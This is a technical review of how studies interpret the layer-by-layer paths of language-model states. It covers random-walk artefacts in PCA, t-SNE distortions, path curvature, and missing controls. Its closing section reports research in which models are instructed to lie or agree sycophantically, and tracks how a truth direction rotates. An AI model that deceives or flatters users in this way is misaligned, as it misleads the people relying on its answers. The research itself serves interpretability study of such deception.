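A cosine wave keeps its shape under this operation. With $v_t = \cos(\pi k (t-\tfrac{1}{2})/n)$, the result is

$$\left(2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right) v_t$$

and the ends work out too, because the wave is flat there. So the eigenvectors are cosine waves, and the eigenvalues of $A$ are

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)}$$

Their sum is $(n^2-1)/6$. Dividing by it gives the share of the variance on axis $k$:

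$$\rho_k = \frac{3}{(n^2-1)\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

where the arrow gives the limit for many steps. (The finite formula as printed by Moore and Ahmed lacks the factor 3.) The first three axes take 61%, 15% and 7%.

The walk crosses from one side to the other once on the first axis, twice on the second (across and back), and three times on the third. Plotting the second axis against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections matched these curves closely.

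Every step of the walk goes in a new direction, so the path isn't nearly flat, even though two axes keep 76% of its variance. The walk also never heads back, although it appears to turn round halfway in the picture.

The limit assumes centred data and many steps. The number of steps matters little, since the exact formula gives 62%, 16% and 7% for only 12 states. Centring matters more. For a walk that starts at the origin, PCA without centring gives shares of $8/(\pi^2(2k-1)^2)$, or 81%, 9% and 3%.

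Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied variants of the random walk. If all steps share a constant drift, the first axis of a long walk follows the drift and the remaining axes behave as before. If each step partly continues the last one, each axis's share of the variance stays the same for a long walk, but the first axes get an even larger share for a short one. A strong pull back to the origin spreads the variance almost evenly across the axes. The paths of two image classifiers during training looked most like a random walk with drift.

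The same effect appears in other fields. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 1994 book on human genetics in which PCA of genetic data produced periodic patterns. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn neuroscientists that the intuitive reading of a dimensionality reduction can be wrong. *The purposeful drunkard* treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. The hidden states of a Transformer have memory because the residual stream is a running sum.

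### How much of the layer order this explains

The derivation's percentages don't apply directly to the results of Ning and colleagues, who processed their data differently. Scaling the states to length 1 doesn't remove the layer order, though, because neighbouring layers stay close and distant ones stay apart. For a random walk from the origin, the cosine between states $s$ and $t$, with $s$ the earlier one, is $\sqrt{s/t}$, which gives 0.96 for states 11 and 12 but only 0.29 for states 1 and 12.

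The second difference is that they fitted the axes to the individual tokens of all passages rather than to the averaged path. Neighbouring layers still tend to land near each other on these axes because they are close in the full space, but the smooth cosine shape is guaranteed only when PCA is fitted to the path itself. A smooth curve in their pictures would therefore be slightly more informative than one from a PCA of the layer averages alone.

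The layers remain separated after averaging, so each layer must add something that many texts have in common. If a layer's update pointed in a different random direction for every token, the updates would largely cancel in the average and the layers would land in nearly the same place. This finding is modest, because an untrained GPT-2 would probably show the same separation. The activations inside its feed-forward networks have a positive average, and multiplying them by random weights gives every token partly the same vector. The 12 or 32 average updates could also be unrelated to each other, in which case the averaged path is itself a random walk.

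### Attention and feed-forward outputs

In the same study, Ning and colleagues also plotted the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward networks before the model adds them to the residual stream. This objection does not apply to those plots, because the outputs are separate updates rather than running sums, so there is no reason for consecutive ones to lie close together. The plots cover only the middle blocks (2 to 8 in GPT-2, 6 to 27 in LLaMA), and Ning and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

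In both models, the attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupied separate regions. This held for PCA on the original vectors, PCA on vectors scaled to length 1, and UMAP on individual outputs without averaging. The PCA on scaled vectors shows that the two groups differ in more than length.

This separation is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven GPT-2 blocks have 14 average outputs, and if we labelled 14 points in a plane at random, a straight line could separate the two labels only about 1% of the time. With LLaMA's 44 outputs, it almost never could. Kornblith and colleagues' CKA result for the attention sublayers of translation encoders is consistent with this, although CKA subtracts the mean and so can't detect that two groups lie in different places.

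The pictures don't show why the attention outputs separate from the feed-forward outputs. All attention outputs may share one constant direction, or they may spread over a set of directions that the feed-forward outputs don't share. Comparing the average cosine between attention outputs from different blocks with the average cosine between attention and feed-forward outputs would help distinguish these cases without a projection, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

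### When a few outliers squeeze the picture

A reviewer asked whether the UMAP pictures were stable, so Ning and colleagues ran UMAP repeatedly. They fitted it to 100,000 randomly chosen outputs and plotted 500,000 others. GPT-2 gave the same pattern each time. For LLaMA, three of six pictures were fine, two had distant outliers that moderately compressed everything else, and one had outliers that squeezed the main group into a small patch. The separation between attention and feed-forward outputs remained visible within the main group in every run.

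They traced the outliers of one run in the first 15 passages. Thirteen had none. One had a single outlier among its 90,068 vectors: the feed-forward output of block 20 at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, all from the attention step of block 19, and 134 of them were at a vertical bar of the kind used to draw tables. The shortest vector in the LLaMA data had a length of 0.87, against a median of 5.73, so the outliers weren't caused by vectors close to zero, which can point in meaningless directions.

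UMAP placed the outliers of the two passages almost on top of each other. Readers can't tell from the picture that the full stop and one of the vertical bars had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 in UMAP's input space.

Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made outliers almost certain, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't get rid of them. Ning and colleagues suspect that a few of the 5.8 million vectors cause the trouble whenever the fitting sample includes them. This would fit the results if there were 40 such vectors and any one were enough, since a sample of 100,000 would include at least one about half the time and a sample of 500,000 about 97% of the time. But the traced passages alone contained 138 outliers, so most outliers would have to be harmless.

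### The helix of positions

To isolate the effect of position, Ning and colleagues averaged the middle-block states over passages and layers, which leaves one point per position. They kept six PCA axes and plotted all 15 pairs of axes. In GPT-2, the positions formed clear curves in every pair. Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia had already described GPT-2's learned position vectors as a helix, a curve that circles while it moves forward.

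PCA of a random walk gives cosine waves because the similarity between its states falls off regularly with the number of steps between them. Similarly, if the similarity of two position vectors depends only on how far apart the positions are, PCA of a long series of them gives approximate sine and cosine waves, whatever else the vectors contain. GPT-2's position vectors start out random and unrelated, so before training the picture would be a shapeless cloud. Training made the vectors of neighbouring positions similar, and the waves largely follow from that.

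The turns and variances along each axis still distinguish a helix from a random walk. In a helix, two axes have equal variance and go through the same number of turns, a quarter turn apart. In a random walk, each axis has a different number of half-waves, and the variance of the $k$th axis is proportional to $1/k^2$. Ning and colleagues show the shapes but don't report the turns or variances. They infer that the pattern has many dimensions because it persists across all 15 pairs. This is reasonable, since a random walk with the same persistence also has many dimensions.

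In LLaMA, which has no position vectors, early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. The pattern disappeared on the later axes. Ning and colleagues leave the cause open. It may be the rotation by which LLaMA encodes position, or the growing number of earlier tokens. Attention averages over those tokens, and adding a second token changes an average much more than adding a 1,001st.

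### Strings and a guitar in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into a series of vectors and feeds them, together with the user's text, into a 32-layer LLaMA-type language model. Wang and colleagues had it describe images. For each word it generated, they recorded the state at every layer in the position from which the model predicts that word. They then ran a single t-SNE on the states of all words from all 32 layers.

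For four images, the states of all words lay close together in the first two layers and spread outwards in later layers. Each word's states formed an almost straight line, with every layer next to the one before. Some lines had a gap between the early and late layers.

In a second test, the model answered the same question about each of 12 images in one word, for example by naming the colour of a flower. The early states of all images formed a narrow band and the later ones fanned out, which Wang and colleagues compare to the neck and body of a guitar. In the last layer, some states drew together again, most clearly for colours.

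They place the boundary between neck and body at the "critical layers", which they had already located by two other methods. First, they applied the output layer to intermediate states and found that the probability of the word the model finally outputs is nearly zero until around layer 20, where it jumps. Second, they compared the predictions of consecutive layers, which differ strongly up to about layer 18 and little after it, apart from late jumps for some words. They present the guitar shape as confirmation of these two measurements, neither of which uses t-SNE.

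### What t-SNE distorts

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true arrangement they knew:

| Data | What t-SNE showed |
|---|---|
| Two groups, one spread ten times as widely as the other | Two groups of about the same size |
| Three groups of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another | Roughly correct distances at perplexity 50, equal distances at lower values |
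| The same three groups with 200 points each | Wrong distances at every perplexity tried |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |
| A tight group inside a group spread 50 times as widely | The outer group as a ring at perplexity 50 |
| A closed knot in three dimensions | At perplexity 2, an unbroken loop in two of five runs and false breaks in three. At perplexity 50, the same picture each time |

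Stopping the program too early also produced pinched, line-like groups from data without any lines.

t-SNE uses smaller widths in crowded regions, which enlarges dense groups and makes all groups come out equal in size. The tight bundle of early states in the LLaVA pictures therefore shows that these states are neighbours, but not how close they are. The gaps in some strings could be real jumps or artefacts like the breaks in the knot. Wang and colleagues don't report the perplexity, the number of steps or any repeated runs, so readers can't tell which.

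Starting t-SNE from the first two PCA coordinates instead of a random layout would make the result repeatable. But for layer paths, it would also start the layout from the cosine curves that PCA produces for a random walk.

### Why unrelated updates form strings

In the test with 12 images, every prompt ends with the same question, so the last token's path starts at the same point for all 12 (LLaMA-type models add no position vector). The early states therefore have to be similar, because they contain only a few updates.

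Now suppose the updates are random, of length 1, and unrelated between layers and between images. The squared distance between two states of the same image is then the number of layers between them. For two different images, the squared distance between the state of one after layer $l$ and the state of the other after layer $m$ is $l + m$, because their paths share no steps.

Within a squared distance of 3, a state after layer 1 has three neighbours from its own path (layers 2, 3 and 4) and 22 from the other 11 images (layers 1 and 2 of each). For a state after layer 20, the farthest state on its own path is layer 1, at a squared distance of 19, while the nearest state of any other image is at 21. From layer 16 on, each state is closer to all 31 other states of its own image than to any state of another image.

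With a common perplexity such as 30, t-SNE would therefore tend to mix the early states of all images and draw each image's later states as a separate string, with neighbouring layers side by side because they are closest. Noise alone would produce a neck and a body this way, with the change near the middle of the network. In a real model, late updates are longer and part of each update is common to all images. Both would shift the boundary later, towards the layers 18 to 20 that Wang and colleagues found by other means. The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, although this doesn't affect the two measurements of the predictions.

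In the test with many words from one description, the paths start from different word vectors. These vectors are short compared with later states, so the same argument roughly holds.

None of this depends on images. Wang and colleagues say their findings are specific to models that process images, but the comparison they describe with a text-only model uses its predictions, not a t-SNE picture. They also suggest that fine-tuning only the deep layers might be enough for a new task, because the early states of different images are alike. Random walks with a common start also have similar early states, so they would support the same advice.

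In the last layer the images regroup by colour, whereas a random walk would keep them apart. This is the most promising detail in the pictures, and counting how many nearest neighbours in the full space share an answer could confirm it.

### Controls

A comparison with random data has already overturned one interpretation of language-model geometry. Earlier work had found that related concepts form regular shapes at right angles to each other, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports similar results from random data. The equivalent test for pictures of layer paths is to simulate random walks with the same number of layers and update lengths as the model, then scale, average and project them in exactly the same way.

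A stricter version of the random walk adds up the model's own updates in a random order, so the path keeps the same start, end and steps. If the picture looks much the same, it contains no information about the order in which the layers work. Comparing against an untrained model tests whether the architecture alone produces the pattern.

Moore and Ahmed offer two further checks. The first is to fit PCA to the first half of a walk and apply the axes to the second half, where the heavy bias towards the first axis largely disappears, though with 12 or 32 layers each half is very short. The second uses distances in the full space. If the updates are unrelated, the squared distance between two layers should equal the sum of the squared lengths of the updates between them. The distance is larger if the updates tend to continue in one direction and smaller if they partly cancel. A version of this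 check on the influenza data showed that the virus was unlikely to be moving in fewer than ten dimensions, although two-dimensional maps had described its evolution well.

| Control | Ning and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with the same processing | No | No |
| The model's updates in random order | No | No |
| Untrained model | No | No |
| Repeated runs | Yes, for UMAP | None reported |
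| Several settings | Yes, for UMAP | None reported |
| Different data for fitting and drawing | Yes, for UMAP | No |
| A measurement without a projection | Vector lengths, and cosines between a few outliers | Predictions at each layer, but no distances between states |

Ning and colleagues checked the separation of attention and feed-forward outputs much more thoroughly than the order of the layers. Their published code already saves every update needed for the random-order control.

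## The length and curvature of a prompt's path through the layers

Two numbers describe a layer path without any projection: how far the state travels from the first layer to the last, and how sharply it changes direction on the way. For a path $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$ with steps $v_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, the length is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|v_\ell\|$$

and the curvature at layer $\ell$ is the angle between the step into that layer and the step out of it:

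$$\kappa_\ell = \arccos\left(\frac{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\|v_\ell\|\,\|v_{\ell+1}\|}\right)$$

Token B in the two-token example moves from (0, 1) to (1, 2) to (5, 4). Its steps are (1, 1) and (4, 2), with lengths of 1.41 and 4.47, so the whole path is 5.89 long. The straight-line distance from start to end is 5.83, so the path is nearly straight. The cosine between the two steps is 6 / (1.41 × 4.47) = 0.95, which gives a curvature of 18 degrees, or 0.32 radians.

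Token A received the same two updates as token B, so their paths have the same length and curvature, even though the second update changed the direction of only B's state.

The baseline for curvature is a random walk, whose successive steps are nearly perpendicular and so give a mean curvature close to 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. A smaller value means that successive updates point partly in the same direction, and a larger one means that they partly cancel. If every step is the sum of a constant drift and an independent part, the cosine between steps equals the fraction of the squared step length that comes from the drift. Path length has no such baseline and depends on the number of layers and the scale of the states, so it can only be compared within one model.

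### Paths over words

Some studies apply the same formula to a different path, one that connects the states of a sentence's successive words at a single layer. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, did this for 8,408 sentences in GPT-2 models. They proposed that a model predicts the next word by straightening this path, because a straight path is easy to extrapolate.

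In the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, the mean angle fell by about 10 degrees from the first layer to the middle layers, then rose again for some sentences. An untrained copy showed no systematic change. The drop was larger in larger models. It also grew with more training text up to 100 million words, but was no larger at a billion. Sentences continued by the model had straighter paths than the human originals, and sentences with more predictable words had slightly straighter ones.

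The absolute angles are roughly 100 to 130 degrees, which makes the extrapolation account doubtful. If the states of successive words were unrelated points of equal length, the angle would be 120 degrees rather than 90, because neighbouring steps share a point that enters them with opposite signs. The sentence paths therefore start out about as crooked as a path through unrelated points and end up only a little straighter. Repeating the last step predicts the next state better than assuming no change only if the angle is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, its error is 1.6 times that of assuming no change. The model could still extrapolate along a few directions in which the path is much straighter than in the whole space, but the average angle is no evidence that it does.

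A slowly changing context could also produce the drop. Suppose each state is the sum of an unrelated word vector of length 1 and a context vector that takes an independent random step of length 0.96 at every word. The angle is then 110 degrees, although neither vector tends to keep moving in the same direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge a similar alternative, in which prediction merely favours slowly changing information, and note that they haven't tested the hypothesis by intervening on the model.

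*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found the same straightening for 600 text sequences in Gemma-2-27B, strongest in layers 15 to 25 and weaker for random text. But *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found almost no persistence of direction from one word to the next at the layer that makes the prediction, and concluded that the model doesn't use the path for its own processing.

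*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that paths over words and paths over layers both became briefly straighter at sentence boundaries. The two required separate measurements because a straight path over words at layer 20 doesn't restrict how each word's representation changed between layers 1 and 20.

### One equation for thousands of prompts

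In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for regularities across many layer paths instead of explaining individual ones. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran 3,000 to 14,000 of these through GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 1,024 coordinates), and saved the last token's state after every layer. The paths clustered tightly around a common average path.

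Sarfati and colleagues calculated the singular vectors of the states at each layer, which are the axes of a PCA without centring. To count how many axes the model needs, they kept only the first $K$ after each layer and compared the resulting next-word probabilities with the original ones. With 256 axes, the average divergence was about 10% of that between the predictions for unrelated texts. The axes rotate gradually from layer to layer, so they describe the paths as lying on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. This is far above the intrinsic dimensions in the tens reported for other models, but it measures something different, the number of linear directions the model needs to keep its prediction roughly intact.

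Their equation predicts a state at layer $t+\tau$ from the state at layer $t$:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^\top x(t) + w$$

It works from right to left:

1. $R(t)^\top$ expresses the state in the axes of layer $t$.
2. $\Lambda$ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the two layers' singular values for that axis.
3. $R(t+\tau)$ places the result on the axes of the later layer.
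4. The noise $w$ accounts for whatever the first three steps miss.

The model itself contains no randomness. Across prompts, the errors of the prediction had a mean near zero, a roughly normal distribution and the same spread in every direction. Their variance was

$$\sigma^2 = \alpha\, e^{\lambda(t+\tau)}$$

with $\lambda = 0.18$, so it grew by about 20% per layer. Sarfati and colleagues then turned the equation into a continuous one, with a drift and a noise term at every depth, and simulated clouds of states that closely resembled the real ones. (*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits an equation of this type to successive sentences of written reasoning, which is again a path through text.)

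The main evidence for the fit is that the predicted cloud resembles the true one. A linear classifier told the two apart with only 46% to 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But the method guarantees much of this similarity. If the states at the two layers have singular value decompositions $U\Sigma V^\top$ and $U'\Sigma'V'^\top$, the first three steps turn the first cloud into $U'\Sigma'V^\top$. This has exactly the same spread around the origin, in every direction, as the true cloud at the later layer, even if the predicted position of every prompt is wrong.

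Sarfati and colleagues give the absolute size of the errors but don't compare it with the spread of the cloud, so it's hard to tell whether individual prompts land in the right place. The variance of the errors depends only on the target layer, which suggests that the predictions are poor along many axes. Predicting layer 12 from layer 11 is about as inaccurate as predicting it from layer 4, and movement alone can't explain this, because a state would move further in eight layers than in one. A likely explanation is that axes of similar strength change places between layers. The equation matches axes by rank, the 300th with the 300th, so it misplaces a state whenever the order changes, even if the state has hardly moved. The errors would then mostly reflect the size of the cloud at the target layer. Because the first equation's variance doesn't shrink for short steps, it also conflicts with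 the continuous version, which adds only about a sixth as much variance over one layer.

Several controls and further models show where the description fails:

- Sequences of random tokens followed a similar path to ordinary text, though a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The common path therefore has little to do with the meaning of the text.
- In an untrained GPT-2, the paths looked straight and nearly parallel, and the errors didn't follow the formula.
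- When only layers 13 to 24 had random weights, the states stopped at their layer-12 position and spread out a little. Random layers may simply write updates too short to move a state that has already grown long.
- In Mistral 7B and the small Llama 3.2 models, the equation failed at the last layer. All models deviated in the first few layers.

The untrained model's paths look straight because of the projection, which is consistent with the 90-degree baseline. If each random layer adds nearly the same vector to every prompt, the first axis of the final states points along the sum of these vectors, and the other axes mostly show how prompts differ. A path shared by all prompts can then turn at every layer in the full space and still look straight in the projection.

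For Llama 2 7B, the paper gives $\alpha = -5.4$, but $\alpha$ is a variance and can't be negative. The value is probably the logarithm of $\alpha$, in which case the 0.64 given for GPT-2 may be a logarithm too.

Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a prompt's meaning lies in its deviation from the average path, so their noise term may contain most of the information useful for interpreting the model. A later conference abstract, *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, extends the approach to other models and reports distinct learning stages.

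### Do reasoning prompts take a more curved path?

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) compare the paths of different kinds of prompts. They wrote 150 short prompts in five families of 30: words from three categories (animals, vehicles and emotions), changes of wording such as "cat" and "a cat", analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words in two contexts each. They ran the prompts through GPT-2 (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers), and averaged the states of all tokens in a prompt, except for single-word concepts, where they used the state at that word.

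| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same with random category labels | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mean curvature, reasoning (radians) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mean curvature, changes of wording (radians) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Growth in distance between two senses of a word | 5.6× | 4.9× | 5.1× |

The curvature for analogies was 0.54 to 0.61 radians, between the values for changes of wording and for reasoning. All of these values are far below the 1.57 radians expected for a random walk. If each step is the sum of a constant drift and a part that is independent from step to step, the drift makes up about 95% of the squared step length for changes of wording and about 70% for reasoning, so even the reasoning paths mostly keep going in one direction.

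Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature measures the complexity of the computation. They don't report whether the models solved the reasoning problems, and GPT-2 is small enough that it may well have failed at many of them. The prompt families also differ in more than difficulty. The number of tokens alone could matter a great deal, because averaging reduces what is specific to each token and keeps what they share. If the drift and the independent part of each step are equally long, a single token's path turns by 60 degrees (1.05 radians) per layer, but the average of ten such tokens turns by only 25 degrees (0.43 radians). If the reasoning prompts were longer, this effect would have made their paths straighter, so it couldn't explain the reported difference. But the effect is large enough that the comparison needs prompts of equal length, with similar words and punctuation, that differ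 only in the number of reasoning steps.

The convergence index is the average distance from a category's prompts to all others, minus the average distance between prompts within the category. The paper's formula uses raw distances, which would grow as the states get longer, but according to the results section, Pandey and colleagues first scaled all states to length 1. The low values for random labels show that the categories are real groups, but not that related prompts converge. Related prompts converge only if the distance within categories falls, and the index can rise without that. For example, if the average distance within a category grows from 0.2 to 0.5 and the distance to other prompts grows from 0.25 to 0.95, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.45 even though every group spreads out.

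In a PCA plot, the animal prompts contract into a compact region, which the paper compares to an attractor, a region that draws in nearby states. Pandey and colleagues fitted the axes to layer 0 alone, so the axes follow the directions in which the input vectors vary most, and the plot may miss differences between the animals at later layers. One could test for an attractor by pushing a state away from its group and checking whether later layers bring it back.

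The distance between two uses of an ambiguous word such as "bank" grew from 0.11 to 0.67 in GPT-2. The paper calls this a factor of 5.6, though the rounded distances give 6.1. In TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, as in LLaMA, the two occurrences start as the same vector, so their starting distance is zero and a growth factor is undefined. The growth factors reported for these models must therefore come from averages over whole sentences, one containing "river" and the other "savings", and would measure how far the sentences move apart rather than the two senses of the word. The distance between uses of the unambiguous control words grew only by a factor of 1.1, which is surprising because Ethayarajh found that context also separates the occurrences of ordinary words.

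Pandey and colleagues divide the layers into three phases, with boundaries at a quarter and three quarters of the depth. In GPT-2, the average cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third. Pandey and colleagues stress that the boundaries agree across models, but this agreement follows from how the boundaries are defined.

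### Why these results need a rerun

The shuffled-layer control, which puts the layers in random order before measuring, can't test two of the four claims, those about the convergence index and the distance between two uses of a word. Each value of these measures comes from a single layer, so shuffling only reorders the values, which would remove the trend from any rising curve. Shuffling does change curvature and path length, but it would also change them for a random walk.

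The reported cosines and bend angles are also hard to reconcile. The cosines between neighbouring layers imply that GPT-2's states turn by at least 450 degrees in total, as seen from the origin. A point moving along a straight line can turn by at most 180 degrees, and each bend in its path adds at most its own angle. For the prompts for changes of wording, 11 bends averaging 0.31 radians add at most about 195 degrees, which limits the total to about 375. Either these prompts had much higher cosines than the average, or the two measurements don't describe the same states.

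The first token raises a further doubt, because its long vector should dominate an average over 5 to 15 tokens in GPT-2's middle layers. If two such averages had a cosine above 0.97, as in the earlier LLaMA example, they would be at most about 0.24 apart after scaling to length 1, so the convergence index couldn't reach 0.41 in those layers. The average would also change direction very little between consecutive middle layers, giving cosines well above the reported 0.70 to 0.85. The problem remains with a single word's state if the prompt is just "cat", because "cat" is then the first token. The researchers may have left out the first token without saying so, or put other words before each concept.

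Another reason for caution is that the caption of the figure on ambiguous words gives a growth factor of 6.5 "in mock data", and the distances in it nearly match those that the text presents as GPT-2's. Until someone reruns the published code on the real models, the table is best read as a list of hypotheses. Pandey and colleagues describe all their findings as observational and call for interventions.

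### States that can still lead to a good prediction

Length and curvature treat all directions alike, but a model's prediction may depend on only a few of them. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, start from the prediction instead. For each layer, they define the set of states from which the remaining layers still reach a low loss:

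$$\mathcal{A}^\ell_\varepsilon = \{X : \mathcal{J}_\ell(X) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $X$ contains the states of all tokens up to the position of the prediction, and $\mathcal{J}_\ell(X)$ is the loss after running $X$ through the layers that follow layer $\ell$. By definition, a path that ends in a good prediction lies inside these sets at every layer. We can measure the shape of each set near such a path to find how far a state can move in each direction before the prediction gets worse.

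For a small change $\delta$ to the state, the model's output probabilities diverge from the original ones by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top K_\ell\, \delta, \qquad K_\ell = J^\top F J$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the change affects the scores of all words in the vocabulary, and $F$ describes how those scores affect the probabilities. The eigenvalues of $K_\ell$ measure sensitivity. A change of length 0.1 causes a divergence of 0.5 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 100, but only 0.00005 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01. The set is narrow in the first direction and wide in the second, and Mudarisov and colleagues picture it as a thin tube around the path. They also call this sensitivity "curvature", but it is the curvature of the loss rather than of the path.

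They first checked the approximation on real models. It predicted the divergence from the model's original output well for changes of moderate size, but it predicted changes in the ordinary training loss much less well, because those depend mainly on a linear term that the approximation omits. They then changed states by equal amounts along sensitive and insensitive directions. Changes along the sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more damage at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the network. Some gap was certain because they had picked the directions by predicted sensitivity, but that did not guarantee such a large one.

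The number of sensitive directions, calculated as the participation ratio of the eigenvalues, grew gradually with depth and stayed far below the number of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of the states, by contrast, peaks early in most models and then falls. Both results can be right, because states may vary widely in directions that don't affect later layers and little in those that determine the next word.

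The practical tests had mixed results. Mudarisov and colleagues used the sensitive directions to decide how strongly to compress each layer in ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. This worked better than uniform compression for several small and medium models but helped little for some of the larger ones. A sensitivity score for individual tokens worked about as well as attention scores for choosing which token updates to skip. When they trained compressed models to imitate the originals, penalising errors in sensitive directions helped in 9 of 14 comparisons with one training method and 10 of 14 with another. With a third method, it helped in 8 of 14 but made the average result worse.

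They didn't calculate the length or curvature of any path. The matrix $K_\ell$ would make this possible, by replacing the ordinary length of a step with $\sqrt{v^\top K_\ell\, v}$. The result would be rough, because real steps between layers are much larger than the small changes for which the approximation holds. But it could show whether a long or winding path, such as the one reported for reasoning prompts, moves in directions that affect the answer.

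## A model told to lie: how the direction from false to true turns across layers

Telling a model to lie about a statement reverses its answer without changing the statement. Researchers can therefore compare honest and lying runs to follow a direction with a known meaning, from false statements to true ones, across the model's layers.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this direction in LLaMA-2 models. They gave the models simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and recorded the state at the closing punctuation mark. In PCA plots of the 13B model, true and false statements were mixed in the earliest layers and separated quickly in the early to middle layers, though compound statements separated somewhat later. The direction also affects the model's answers. Adding the vector from the average false state to the average true state closed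 up to 85% of the gap between the 13B model's answers to false and true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest one reason training produces such a direction. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, a model that distinguishes true from false can better predict the text that follows. They reproduced this in a one-layer Transformer.

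### Two instructions for the same statements

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, examined what happens to this direction when the prompt tells the model to lie. At each layer, they subtract the average state of the false statements from the average state of the true ones:

$$d_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{true}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{false}}$$

They call $d_\ell$ the factuality direction, calculate it once with the model told to be honest and once with it told to lie, and take the cosine between the two directions. They use PCA only for plots and calculate every cosine in the full space.

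The subtraction cancels whatever all the states under one instruction have in common, so an instruction could shift them all equally without changing the cosine. A few coordinates with large variance could still dominate the cosine, as Timkey and van Schijndel found for ordinary states, and the paper doesn't mention standardising the coordinates.

Yang and colleagues got their main results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the measurements on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One of their statements is "Antananarivo is a name of a country", which is false. Llama answers "False" when the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant" and "True" when it is "Lie on the following question". They wrote 156 versions of the lying prompt, kept the honest prompt fixed, and left out trials in which the model didn't follow the prompt.

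They compared lying with three other tasks:

- **Sycophancy** (100 prompts). The system prompt tells the model to agree with the user, who states the wrong opinion about each statement.
- **Spatial perspective** (20 prompts). Alice and Bob face each other across a table, with an object on Alice's left or right. The control question asks where it is from Alice's point of view, and the experimental one asks about Bob's. The direction here runs from left to right instead of from false to true.
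- **Hallucination** (20 prompts). This is a negative control, because nothing tells the model to change its answer. It compares questions that the model answers correctly in at least 8 of 10 attempts with questions that it gets wrong at least 8 times.

In the lying task, the directions from false to true statements under the two instructions start out parallel. From about layer 9 of 32 they diverge, becoming perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the end.

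### How large the turn is

To express the turn as one number, Yang and colleagues take the largest drop in the cosine $c$ from any layer $i$ in the first half of the network to any layer $j$ in the second half:

$$r = \max_{i,\,j}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

This rotation score is 0 if the cosine never drops and 2 if it drops from 1 to −1. The researchers also shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time, to see how often random labels would produce a score as high.

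| Task | Average rotation score | Share of shuffles that did as well (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | Below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 1.40 | Below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (control) | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

If the cosine starts at 1, a score of 1.45 means it falls to −0.45, an angle of 117 degrees. "Nearly opposite" therefore describes the example in the pictures better than it describes the average lying prompt.

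The control's score of 0.88 is surprisingly high for a task that should show no rotation. This may be partly because the score is the largest of 256 differences between layers, so noise in the cosines can only raise it. Yang and colleagues add that the hallucinated answers form curved shapes in the PCA plots, so a single direction describes them poorly.

The sycophancy result fails the paper's test, although the main text presents it as a clear case of rotation. Shuffled labels produced as much rotation 63% of the time. But the test may be too strict. A random split usually puts a few more true statements in one group than in the other. If truth accounts for much of the variation between states, and both conditions get the same shuffled labels, the shuffled directions will point partly along the real ones and rotate with them.

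Another problem with the sycophancy task is that the user's opinion is always wrong, so every true statement comes with "I think this is False" and every false one with "I think this is True". The direction from false to true in this task may partly reflect which of these two words the user's opinion contains.

Olmo followed the lying prompts less reliably than Llama and had noisier curves. Llama also failed to lie in some trials, and including them lowered its average score for lying to 1.29.

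### The paths of single prompts

The factuality direction is a difference between averages, so it can't show what happens to a single prompt. Yang and colleagues followed single prompts by projecting their states at every layer onto three directions: from false to true, from the honest to the lying instruction, and from failed to successful lies. A lie fails when the model is told to lie but answers truthfully.

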